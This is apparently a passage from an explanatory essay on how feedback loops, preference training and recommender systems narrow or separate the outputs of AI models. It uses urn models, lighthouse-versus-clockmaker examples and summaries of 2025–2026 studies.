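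If two different openings tie for the highest appeal and start with shares of 30% and 10%, they end with 75% and 25%, because selection favors them equally and so preserves their ratio. An opening with a starting probability of zero never gains any share, however appealing it is.

### Why this is selection and not luck

In this model, every parallel world with the same taste ends up with the same favourite. Lighthouses win even if they start with only 10%, although they then take about 44 rounds to reach 90%. Concentration rises to its maximum while unpredictability stays at zero, which is the pattern steady selection produces.

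Chance can still determine the outcome when batches are small. If only one opening in a batch of 100 is a lighthouse, replacement eliminates lighthouses about four times in five, despite the 55% preference. If lighthouses start with half the batch, they almost always take over. When users like two answers equally, the answers' shares drift randomly, as they would in a loop without preferences.

Keeping old data slows the effect of users' preferences as much as it slows the effect of chance. If the company adds each round's picks to a growing pool, each new batch changes the pool less than the last. After 100 rounds, lighthouses' share is about 60%, and reaching 90% takes about five billion rounds. That number is so large because every batch is the same size. The share would change faster if the company gave recent picks more weight or collected more of them each year.

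Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit of very many candidates, repeated selection is equivalent to a standard form of preference training. This training maximises reward minus a weighted penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this limit, t rounds of selection give the same result as one training run with a penalty weight of 1/t, so ten rounds match one run with a weight of 1/10.

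They also tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round the model produced 50,000 images, and simulated users kept 2,500. When those users preferred airplanes, airplanes displaced the other nine classes within ten rounds. In another experiment, the simulated users favoured images that a classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever their class. Some classes still became much more common than others, because the classifier tended to give their images higher confidence. Three independent runs produced similar curves, as expected under steady selection.

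Reference data limits how far users' choices can shift the model. Suppose part of each round's training data is a fixed set with equal numbers of lighthouse and clockmaker examples, and the rest is the answers users picked from pairs.

| Reference data in each round | Long-run share of lighthouses |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |

These shares don't depend on where the model starts. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that favoured confident identification, the classes stayed roughly equal when real photographs made up two thirds of the training data. The average reward rose and then levelled off.

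### Tastes that drift towards what the model produces

All of this assumes that users' taste never changes. In the loop that Wei and colleagues study, taste moves a little each round towards the average of what the model produces. People who see many lighthouses come to like them more and pick them more often, so the next model writes more of them.

When the model trains only on users' picks, any single answer can be a resting point, where the model produces nothing else, users want nothing else, and neither changes. Which resting point the system reaches can depend on where it starts. Suppose there are two styles, lighthouses and clockmakers. People who see only lighthouses prefer them 55% of the time, people who see only clockmakers prefer clockmakers 55% of the time, and tastes adjust immediately to the model's current mix. An even split stays even, but a small lead grows. A model that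 starts at 51% lighthouses reaches 90% in about 85 rounds, while one that starts at 49% lighthouses ends up dominated by clockmakers. An urn with an exponent above 1 produces the same kind of lock-in.

The paper's general theorem is weaker than this example. It guarantees lock-in only for an answer that is already close to complete dominance. Even if the options have no features in common, the answer must start with more than 87.5% of the model's output, and users' taste must already be close to it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an answer with a slight early lead will become dominant.

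Wei and colleagues' experiment also provides little evidence about small leads. They used CIFAR-10 again, and the model began with about 10% of its images in each class. When simulated users began by caring only about airplanes, airplanes rose above 95% of the model's images in 20 rounds, and the same happened with cats when users began by caring only about cats. But the users' taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so they still had most of their original taste at the end. Fixed tastes that differed between the two runs would have produced much the same result.

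Enough reference data leaves only one stable outcome. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the airplane and cat runs both stayed near an even mix. Wei and colleagues prove that some level of reference data always achieves this, but their threshold is far too strict in practice because it covers the worst case. For this experiment, it would allow only about one generated image in ten billion. In the two-style example, it would require about 92% reference data, but 5% is enough to bring every starting mix back to an even split. At 1%, the style that leads early still settles near a 95% share.

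The result depends heavily on what the reference data contains. In a further experiment, evenly mixed reference data made up half of the training data, and the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks all fell below 8%. Reference data designed to protect those four classes kept them above 8% while making up only a third of the training data. Reference data can also make separate assistants alike. If two companies had similar users and used the same human text as reference data, their assistants would approach the same mix of answers, even if chance had led them to favour different answers early on.

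This model produces lock-in only if no part of people's taste is fixed. If exposure can raise the preference for lighthouses to at most 55%, but people have a stronger lasting preference for clockmakers, lighthouses can't stay dominant. The outcome therefore depends on how much exposure changes taste, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

### Users who disagree

Another strong assumption is that all users share one taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead model two groups with different tastes. Each pick follows one group's taste with probability q and the other's with probability 1 − q. They prove that the model can keep producing both groups' favourites indefinitely without any real data. If each group has little interest in the other's favourites, the two sets of favourites make up shares of the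 model's long-run output close to q and 1 − q. Under stricter conditions, this outcome is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the compromise that maximises the weighted product of the two groups' gains.

The result depends on users seeing many candidate answers. Suppose 70% of users always pick a lighthouse if they see one, and the other 30% always pick a clockmaker if they see one. The long-run share of clockmakers varies with the number of candidates each user sees.

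| Candidates shown | Long-run share of clockmakers |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 10 | 29% |
| Very many | 30% |

When clockmakers are rare, showing K candidates makes one about K times as likely to appear, but only 30% of users will pick it. The clockmakers' share therefore grows only if 0.3 × K is more than 1, which takes at least four candidates. An assistant that asks users to compare two answers would lose the minority's favourite completely, while an image generator that shows four pictures would keep it, but at a share well below 30%.

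Mild disagreement isn't enough to preserve both styles either. Suppose users see very many candidates, but each group prefers its own favourite style only 55% of the time in a direct comparison. The minority's style then dies out whenever the majority makes up more than 55% of users. In all these cases the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and tastes, not on early luck.

### A small fixed preference against strong feedback

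Retraining can also recover from an early lead even when most of what users do reflects the model's own influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example in which clicks depend 90% on how a platform ranks items and 10% on the items' quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking them by quality.

In this argument, each item's result is α times its fixed quality plus β times the score the current model gives it. The next model learns this result as the item's new score. Suppose α = 0.1, β = 0.9, and lighthouses are 10 points better in quality than another item but start 50 points behind it in score. After one round the gap is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−50), or 44 points behind. The effect of the initial deficit shrinks by a tenth each round, while the quality difference adds 1 point every round. Lighthouses are ahead after 18 rounds, and their lead then approaches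 10 points.

If β is above 1, early leads grow without limit. To prevent this, Hardt proposes penalizing large scores, which divides every new score by 1 + δ. Leads then shrink if δ is larger than β − 1. When only the order of the items matters, rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round also works for any positive β.

An urn's reinforcement exponent plays the same role as β if scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' chances. In the long run, an exponent of 0.9 multiplies a fixed difference in quality by 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, which turns a 53% preference into a 74% share. An exponent of 2 doubles the log-odds each round, so the leader's share approaches 100% unless something like Hardt's penalty limits it. The penalty in standard preference training instead pulls the model towards its starting point, and so preserves whatever answers it favoured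 there.

The result depends crucially on the assumption that the model's influence adds to that of quality, on a scale the training method can learn. This assumption fails in an urn with an exponent of 2, where luck still decides the leader even if one pick in ten ignores popularity. A 10% share of independent judgement therefore does not guarantee recovery under every kind of feedback.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of real and generated text. If each round's training data is 10% fresh real text and the rest comes from the latest model, any departure from the real text's frequencies halves in about seven rounds. If the company instead keeps all its old data and 10% of each addition is real, the departure halves only each time the total data grows about 1,024-fold. Keeping old data protects a model from sudden collapse but makes an early mistake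 last much longer.

### Answers that stop appearing

Hardt's theorems also assume that every item remains in view. Ferbach and colleagues similarly assume unlimited outputs, so even a very rare answer still appears. Real systems may stop trying an answer after a few bad results. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues study a system that retrains greedily, always using what looks best so far and never trying alternatives just to learn about them. In their model, users also adapt their behaviour to the system, and prompts convey only part of what users want.

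They find that the system has a positive probability of settling on an inferior outcome in every version of the problem. In some versions, it ends up worse than it began. This happens even though the AI's objective matches its users', so conflicting incentives can't be the cause.

A simpler example shows how always choosing the style with the best average rating can permanently favour the worse one by chance. Suppose users like 60% of lighthouse openings and 50% of clockmaker openings. A service tries each style once and from then on shows whichever has the higher average rating. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the lighthouse gets a dislike and the clockmaker gets a like. The lighthouse's average is then zero and the clockmaker's always stays above zero, so the service never tries a lighthouse again. The service therefore has at least a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse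 style, even though it uses average ratings rather than total popularity. Showing a random style in a few per cent of cases would eventually correct the mistake.

*NOVA* (2026) reaches a related result about whether AI systems can keep making discoveries. When retraining reinforces only outputs that someone has already accepted, a possible discovery can lose its chance of ever appearing, even if the first model could have produced it. Mixing in a fixed base distribution at every round prevents this. In these models, reference data therefore limits how far users' preferences can push the model and also brings back answers that would otherwise disappear.

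### Models trained on one another's outputs

Urn dynamics could still help to explain why rival assistants agree if training on one another's outputs links their urns. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from a large set of answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Developers can also train a model on a rival's outputs by accident. Vu and colleagues point out that developers collect text from the same websites, and cite an estimate that AI wrote up to 40% of recent content on some popular sites, such as Quora.

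Suppose assistant A opens 70% of its stories with a lighthouse and assistant B opens 30% that way. In every round, each trains on a mix of 90% its own outputs and 10% the other's. The 40-point gap shrinks by a fifth each round, to about 4 points after ten rounds. Both assistants approach 50%, so each becomes more varied as the two become more alike. If both keep all their old data, the gap still closes, but it halves only when the data has grown 32-fold.

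Vu and colleagues report, from both theory and experiments with language models, that models gained from ideas their own data had lacked but became more alike in their performance on shared tasks. The benefit depends on models starting with different data, and it disappears as they converge.

Chance variation can also spread between linked urns. If A happens to produce too many lighthouses in one round, some of them reach B, and B's outputs later return to A. In the long run the two behave like one larger urn, and both end up with the same most common answer, which depends partly on chance. If assistants have been training on each other's text, their agreement therefore doesn't rule out popularity feedback.

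Private data can preserve differences between models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks of any number of models, each with its own real data. It shows that exchanging generated data makes the models more alike, and that the effect grows with the share of generated data in training. For example, A and B might each take half their training data from a fixed private stock and half from a common pool of both models' outputs. If A's stock is 70% lighthouses and B's is 30%, the models settle at 60% and 40%. Half of the original gap remains for as long as they keep using those stocks.

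The network can also amplify disturbances. In Wei, Zhang and Zhang's analysis, a small change in one model alters the data that other models receive, and part of the change returns to the first model. If the change shrinks with every loop, the network returns to equilibrium. This result applies only near an equilibrium, which they assume exists.

For a single model with a fixed taste, training on more of users' picks always moves it closer to what they like. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. If A's users prefer lighthouses and B's users prefer clockmakers, each model keeps receiving text that suits the other's users. Training A on more of its users' picks also changes what B learns, and B's altered outputs then return to A, which can weaken or even reverse the benefit to A's users.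 If both models also train on enough real data, the pair still settles at the same stable point wherever it starts, but that point may suit A's users less well than the one reached with fewer of their picks.

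## Training experiments on how user preferences narrow or separate models

Users' preferences can narrow a model even without a loop. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in preference training. By Ferbach and colleagues' result, one such run can narrow a model as much as 10 to 100 rounds of selection. A model could therefore lose much of its variety in a single run, before its own answers affect any later training.

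### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this loss to typicality bias, a tendency among raters to favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They cite findings in psychology that people come to like things they see often and tend to believe statements that are easy to read.

They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how predictable each answer was to a pretrained model. The more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful, and this happened about 59% of the time when it was more predictable by one standard deviation.

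In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't match the answers for correctness, and in one dataset the rater was GPT-4. Even the HelpSteer result may not be pure bias, since clear writing could be both more helpful and more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, so a fair test has to hold quality fixed. It also finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly it favors predictable writing when judging.

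The effect on a trained model follows from the formula for preference training. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's starting probability p by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. If raters' taste for typical text adds α × log p to the reward, this multiplies the probability by a further p^(α/β). For equally good answers, the final probability is therefore proportional to

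p^(1 + α/β).

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.5, and two answers that start at 60% and 40% end at 65% and 35%. (Zhang and colleagues' estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, apply to average predictability per piece of text, so they can't go straight into this formula.)

An exponent above 1 makes this resemble a steep urn, but early luck doesn't affect which answer wins. The pretrained model already determines which answer is typical, and typicality bias amplifies that tendency, so every copy trained this way would favour the same answer.

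### How a small majority becomes a near-certain answer

Preference training also amplifies majority preferences that don't come from familiarity. In the two-answer case that Slocum and colleagues work out, the usual method sets the gap between the answers' rewards equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. If 80% of raters prefer a lighthouse opening to a clockmaker opening, the odds are 4 to 1. Training then multiplies the model's starting odds of writing the lighthouse opening by 4^(1/β). With β = 0.1 this is 4^10, or about a million, so a model that started with an even split would write the lighthouse opening 99.9999% of the time.

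The table applies the same formula to smaller majorities, again from an even start.

| Raters who prefer lighthouses | Lighthouses at β = 1 | Lighthouses at β = 0.1 | Lighthouses at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The starting model still matters when the majority is small. If it wrote about lighthouses only 10% of the time, a 55% preference for them with β = 0.1 would raise their share to 45%. An 80% preference would still raise it above 99.99%.

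The formula also amplifies sampling accidents. Suppose a population is evenly divided between lighthouses and clockmakers, and a company asks 100 people which they prefer. The share who choose lighthouses has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a result of 55% would not be unusual. With β = 0.1, that result produces a model that writes about lighthouses 88% of the time. A second company with a different 100 raters could end up with a model that mostly writes about clockmakers. In practice, a reward model learns from many prompts at once, which averages out some of these accidents.

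Siding with the majority can be useful when disagreement comes from mistakes. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. They propose splitting the penalty into two parts, with one weight for variety and another for staying close to the starting model. Setting the variety weight to 1 would make a model that starts out evenly split between answers match the raters' proportions. In their experiments, intermediate settings worked best because quality eventually fell as variety rose.

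These formulas describe the end point of training, which a real run may not reach. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and tracked how the models changed during training. Models trained on example answers chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to topics left out of training.

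The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognise which answer fitted the requested value. A little extra training on recognition raised the Llama models' success rate from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their new default. Dierking and colleagues made the training deliberately one-sided, so ordinary assistants may lose less of this ability. But if a model can't give a minority view when a user asks for it, later feedback can't reinforce that view.

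### Which stage of training removes variety

Researchers can look for a loss of variety by saving a model after each training stage and comparing the saved versions' answers. Many open models go through three stages after pretraining, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

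*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks. The Think version is a reasoning model, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each training stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
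|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues link the early drop in Think's variety to its training examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct's examples came from more sources. But comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of those sources, because Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned weights and regained some variety before DPO.

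Think thus lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. Preferences could still have contributed to the loss, because the two models that wrote its training examples had themselves been post-trained. If preferences narrowed those models' answers, Think could have learned the narrower range by imitating them.

Other experiments also find large losses of diversity during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, at 45% after pretraining, 21% after fine-tuning and 11% after DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) finds that OLMo 2's diversity fell at every stage. *The One-Word Census* (2026) finds that OLMo 3.1's one-word answers became more like those of other models mostly during fine-tuning. However, comparisons with a pretrained model can exaggerate the loss, because part of the change comes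 from the model learning to answer questions at all.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) instead places most of the loss at the DPO stage. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share of questions for which all ten said much the same thing. For Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, the share was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4% after DPO. For a small version of Tülu 3, it was only 0.5% at the end of training. This measure counts a question only when all ten answers agree, so it can miss the partial narrowing that Zhang and colleagues found in poems by the larger Tülu 3.

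Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On one test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On a programming test, less than 10% remained. In story writing, which has no correct answers, both versions lost 63% of their diversity, but another model judged their stories better than the pretrained model's in over 97% of comparisons.

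A model that gives similar answers by default can also still be capable of varied ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 for several poems with a probability for each, diversity after DPO was about 30%, nearly three times as high as when they asked for one poem at a time.

### Favourites that were there before training

If fine-tuning removes most of the variety, the favourites could come from the fine-tuning examples or from the pretrained model. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by controlling the examples. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 3.1 model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics. The model still developed favourites for most of those topics, such as the river for time.

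The team then added a single metaphor for each topic. The added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic, when it was already the model's most common one, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the river still appeared in 48% of the answers about time.

In a classic urn, an added ball raises the chance of its colour by the same amount whether the colour is common or rare, as long as neither dominates. In this experiment, one example raised the chance of an image far more if the model already favoured it. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing favourites rather than introducing new ones. But in their own results, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, so repetition can establish a new favourite. A few accidental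 likes for an unusual answer may still have no detectable effect.

They also report that most of their test prompts had average similarity scores above 0.7 after fine-tuning, and that scores rose modestly later. This is weaker evidence than the metaphors, because Schaeffer and colleagues found comparable scores when answers to the same prompt had different ideas.

### Fine-tuning can also leave a model too varied

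Whether a model is too repetitive depends on what it is compared with. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare the chance that two of a model's answers match with the chance that two human answers match. When the answers are distinct options, each chance is the sum of the options' squared shares. If the model's chance divided by the human chance is above 1, the model is too repetitive, and if it is below 1, the model is too varied.

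Suppose 80% of human writers choose a lighthouse and 20% a clockmaker. Two human answers match 68% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits evenly match 50% of the time, so its ratio to the human rate is 0.74 and it is too varied. A model that chooses the lighthouse 95% of the time has a ratio of 1.33.

Small samples raise the ratio, just as small batches reduce diversity in a retraining loop. Models trained on different samples favor different answers, so each model becomes narrower as the models grow more different from one another. Systematic errors can lower the ratio, as when a model starts with an even split and has not yet learned that people prefer lighthouses.

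Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models on three large social surveys and a collection of human computer programs. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were too repetitive on the surveys, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On the programs, the models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. More human examples moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. The researchers also prove that the gap in matching chances can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human answers and the model's, so the gap must vanish as the model learns the human distribution.

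Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make a model repetitive. The examples in these experiments kept people's disagreements in proportion, whereas preference training with a small β turns a 60% majority into a 98% share of the model's answers.

### Models trained on opposed audiences

All of these studies examine how varied one model is. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) asked whether feedback from different users makes initially identical models disagree. They focused on politics because an earlier experiment had found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude.

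The researchers started with two copies of a model and survey data on how Democrats and Republicans answer political questions. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers and 50 simulated users compared them. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and the other's were 90% Republicans. Each simulated user preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. They then trained each copy on its own users' preferences using DPO.

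They tested each pair on 160 new questions that divide the parties, and repeated the whole procedure five times for each kind of model.

| Model | New questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 20.6% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Randomness in training can also make two copies drift apart, but it wouldn't keep producing the same political order. This consistency matters because the main experiment had no pairs trained on the same audience to show how far copies drift apart by chance.

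Weaker training greatly reduced disagreement between the copies. With a lower learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement from 20.6% to 32.9%.

Some of the differences appeared on topics that the researchers had removed from training. When they left out one political area at a time, the Qwen copies disagreed on 39.8% of questions in the missing areas, and the difference followed party lines in every run. Mistral's political differences carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. For GPT-OSS, the direction of the difference varied with the topic and the wording of the prompt. Feedback on one question can therefore act like balls added to several urns,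 though the number of urns depends on the model.

Törnberg and colleagues pooled the feedback by replacing part of each audience with simulated users drawn from the whole survey population. This removed most of the disagreement.

| Feedback from the shared population | Questions on which the two copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

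The last row is also a small parallel-worlds test, since both copies drew their users separately from the same population. They ended up nearly the same, which suggests that the chance differences between their users had little effect in one pass. But the researchers ran each level of pooling only once, on a very small model with half a billion weights.

We can infer little about today's assistants from the size of these effects. The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, the simulated users had less varied opinions than real members of either party, and the researchers chose test questions on which the parties differ most. The experiment does show that an audience's ratings can shift a model in a consistent direction, even on questions the audience didn't rate.

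### The audience decides which kind of sameness appears

Törnberg and colleagues recorded one answer per question from each model, so they didn't measure whether the models also became more repetitive. Slocum and colleagues' formula suggests that models can become more different from each other while each becomes more repetitive. Suppose assistants A and B start with an even mix of lighthouses and clockmakers, and β is 0.1. In A's audience 60% prefer lighthouses, and in B's audience 60% prefer clockmakers.

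| Feedback used | Lighthouses from A | Lighthouses from B | Chance that two answers from A match | Chance that an answer from A matches one from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant's own audience | 98% | 2% | 97% | 3% |
| Both audiences, weighted equally | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both audiences, with A's three times as large | 88% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Separate feedback makes each assistant repetitive and the two assistants different. Someone who used only one would see homogenisation and would have to compare the two to see that they disagree. Pooling the feedback makes the assistants alike, but how repetitive they are depends on how evenly the combined audience is divided. In the last row, 55% of the pooled raters prefer lighthouses, and both assistants choose lighthouses 88% of the time.

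None of the results in these rows depend on early luck. Steady selection can give assistants different favourites if their audiences differ, so different favourites are good evidence for urn dynamics only if the assistants had the same audience. Likewise, a similar mix of raters would explain agreement between rival assistants just as well as linked urns would.

### From one pass to repeated training

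A one-pass experiment measures how far a given set of preferences moves a model. The effect over several releases depends partly on which model each release is trained from. Suppose 55% of raters prefer stories about lighthouses, β is 0.1 and the first release writes about them 88% of the time. If the company trains the next release from the original pretrained model with the same raters, that release also writes about lighthouses 88% of the time. If it starts from the latest release and penalises movement away from that release, the odds of a lighthouse multiply by 7.4 a second time and the share reaches 98%.

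The effect of typicality bias depends in the same way on which model each release starts from. With an exponent of 1.5 and two equally good answers that start at 60% and 40%, the more common answer's share stays at 65% if every release starts from the pretrained model. If each release starts from the previous one, and raters come to find the answers that model gives most often more typical, the share rises to 71% after two releases and 80% after three.

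One-pass studies also keep the candidate answers and the users fixed. In Törnberg and colleagues' test with more simulated users, every candidate answer still came from the original model. In a real training loop, the updated model would write the next candidates, and different people might start using it.

Törnberg and colleagues simulated that last possibility with 5,000 users and four assistants. The assistants started with small random differences on a political scale from −1 to 1. In each round, users tended to choose an assistant close to their own views. Each assistant then moved 5% of the way towards the average feedback from its users, with a pull of 1% back towards the centre.

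The assistants moved apart and attracted increasingly different users. Their final positions had a correlation of 0.97 with their starting positions, so small chance differences at the start largely determined which side each assistant ended up on. An urn produces the same kind of path dependence, but here it made rival assistants less alike. When all four instead learned from pooled feedback, the differences between them shrank by 6% a round.

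Whether the differences grow depends on how strongly users respond to small political differences between assistants. The researchers inferred a range for the strength of this response from the earlier experiment on people's choices, and within that range the differences could either grow or fade. The main simulation used a value near the top of the range. The researchers have not tested whether people can notice the differences their training created, or would switch assistants because of them.

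## Assistants that recommend or retrieve existing items

An assistant that recommends a film, a hotel or a software library chooses among things that already exist, so it resembles an urn more closely than an assistant that writes stories does. Each item is a colour, and each purchase, play or citation of that item adds a ball of its colour.

Pólya urn dynamics still require a feedback loop. Suppose a hotel gets 30% of a town's bookings, and an assistant gives it 50% of its recommendations because its training text mentions that hotel most. If one traveller in five follows the assistant and the rest choose as before, the hotel's share rises to 34% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50) and stays there. This static bias towards a popular item becomes popularity feedback only if the extra bookings lead the assistant to recommend the hotel even more.

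### Variety for each person and for everyone together

Researchers studied such loops in recommender systems, which suggest products and songs on websites, long before people asked chatbots for advice. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of this work to Fleder and Hosanagar, who argued in 2009 that recommendations can widen the range of things each person consumes while concentrating total demand on fewer items. In 2018, Chaney and colleagues showed with simulated users that small initial biases can grow into large imbalances as users and the algorithm adapt to each other. Other studies, including a field experiment on Spotify, found that recommendations made individuals' listening less varied.

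The variety each person buys and the total variety people buy can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 shoppers each make ten purchases a year. Without recommendations, each shopper buys two products five times each, and no two shoppers buy the same product. With recommendations, everyone buys the same five bestsellers twice each. Each shopper now buys five different products instead of two, but the group as a whole buys only five instead of 200.

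Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real records. The shopping data covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the music data covered 9,254 artists and 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people play. For each choice, a simulated user either picked from a recommender's list of 20 items or chose alone. The probability of picking from the list was called the adoption rate. The researchers retrained the recommender every simulated month on the resulting choices. They tried eight recommenders and five adoption rates, from 0 to 100%.

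The Gini coefficient measured how unequal purchases or plays were, both across all items and within each person's history. On Amazon, total purchases generally became more concentrated as people followed recommendations more often. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the coefficient across items rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Each person's purchases were about as evenly spread as before, or slightly more so. On Last.fm, each person's listening became much more even, while total concentration changed little.

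The Amazon shoppers who broadened their purchases mostly moved towards items that were already popular. On Last.fm, the top artists gained almost no new listeners, and with SpectralCF people mainly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew. So people didn't always explore more when their listening became more even.

Those results compare different adoption rates at the end of the two years. Within each simulation, individuals' choices became less even over time at every adoption rate, so Barlacchi and colleagues consider the apparent gain in individual variety misleading. But the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause.

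The simulated users also respond to popularity when they choose alone. Their options come mostly from bestsellers and their own past favourites. Apart from random noise and a bonus for rare items, the chance of picking an option is proportional to

(1 + s)^(G/τ),

where s is the item's popularity, G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own history and τ measures how readily that user explores. This is nearly an urn with a reinforcement exponent of G/τ. A user with a G of 0.6 and a τ of 0.3 has an exponent of 2, which is steep enough for lock-in if everyone behaves that way. The simulation therefore compares two kinds of popularity feedback, one with a recommender and one without.

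The measure of individual variety, the Gini coefficient, can also show a loss of variety when someone tries something new. Someone who has bought coffee and tea five times each has a coefficient of 0. If that person then tries cocoa once, the coefficient rises to 0.24, which indicates less variety.

Much of the concentration on Amazon may also come from static bias. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR concentrated purchases the most, and under all three the overlap between shoppers' histories more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. In tests before the simulation began, these three recommended only about 2%, 4% and 7% of the catalogue, while each of the other five recommenders covered at least 39%. Shoppers who followed such narrow lists would have bought similar things even without retraining. Running the simulation without retraining would show how much the feedback loop added.

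Barlacchi and colleagues repeated each simulation five times but reported averages and did not compare which items became favourites in each run. Their results therefore don't show whether early luck determined the favourites.

### Language models inside a recommender

The recommenders in that study learn mainly from who bought what. A language model has habits from its training text that could lead it to favour well-known items before any user has made a choice. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three ways of adding a language model to a recommender, using records of films, Amazon books and businesses on the review site Yelp.

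In one design, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented purchases for items that had none, to give new items a chance of being recommended. In another, GPT-4o wrote profiles of users and items, and a conventional recommender learned from them. In the third, an older open model from Meta chose the recommendations itself. For each design, the researchers compared the average popularity of the recommended items with that of the items people later chose.

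Both designs that used GPT-4o, including the one meant to help new items, favoured popular items more than people did. This was true in all three sets of records, and already in the first round. The model that chose recommendations directly showed about the same popularity bias as people, or slightly less. Park and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it invented between 4% and 13% of the items it recommended, such as a restaurant called "BistroChili's".

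The profiles show another way a model can make recommendations more similar without feedback. GPT-4o predicted that many of the film viewers were film critics, an occupation that doesn't appear in the data. If a model describes different people in the same way, a recommender that learns from those descriptions may recommend similar items to them.

Park and colleagues then ran a loop of five rounds in which users accepted every recommendation and the system trained on the results. The bias towards popular items kept growing. However, they measured popularity by counting interactions in the training data. If that count included the interactions the loop had added, part of the growth would be automatic.

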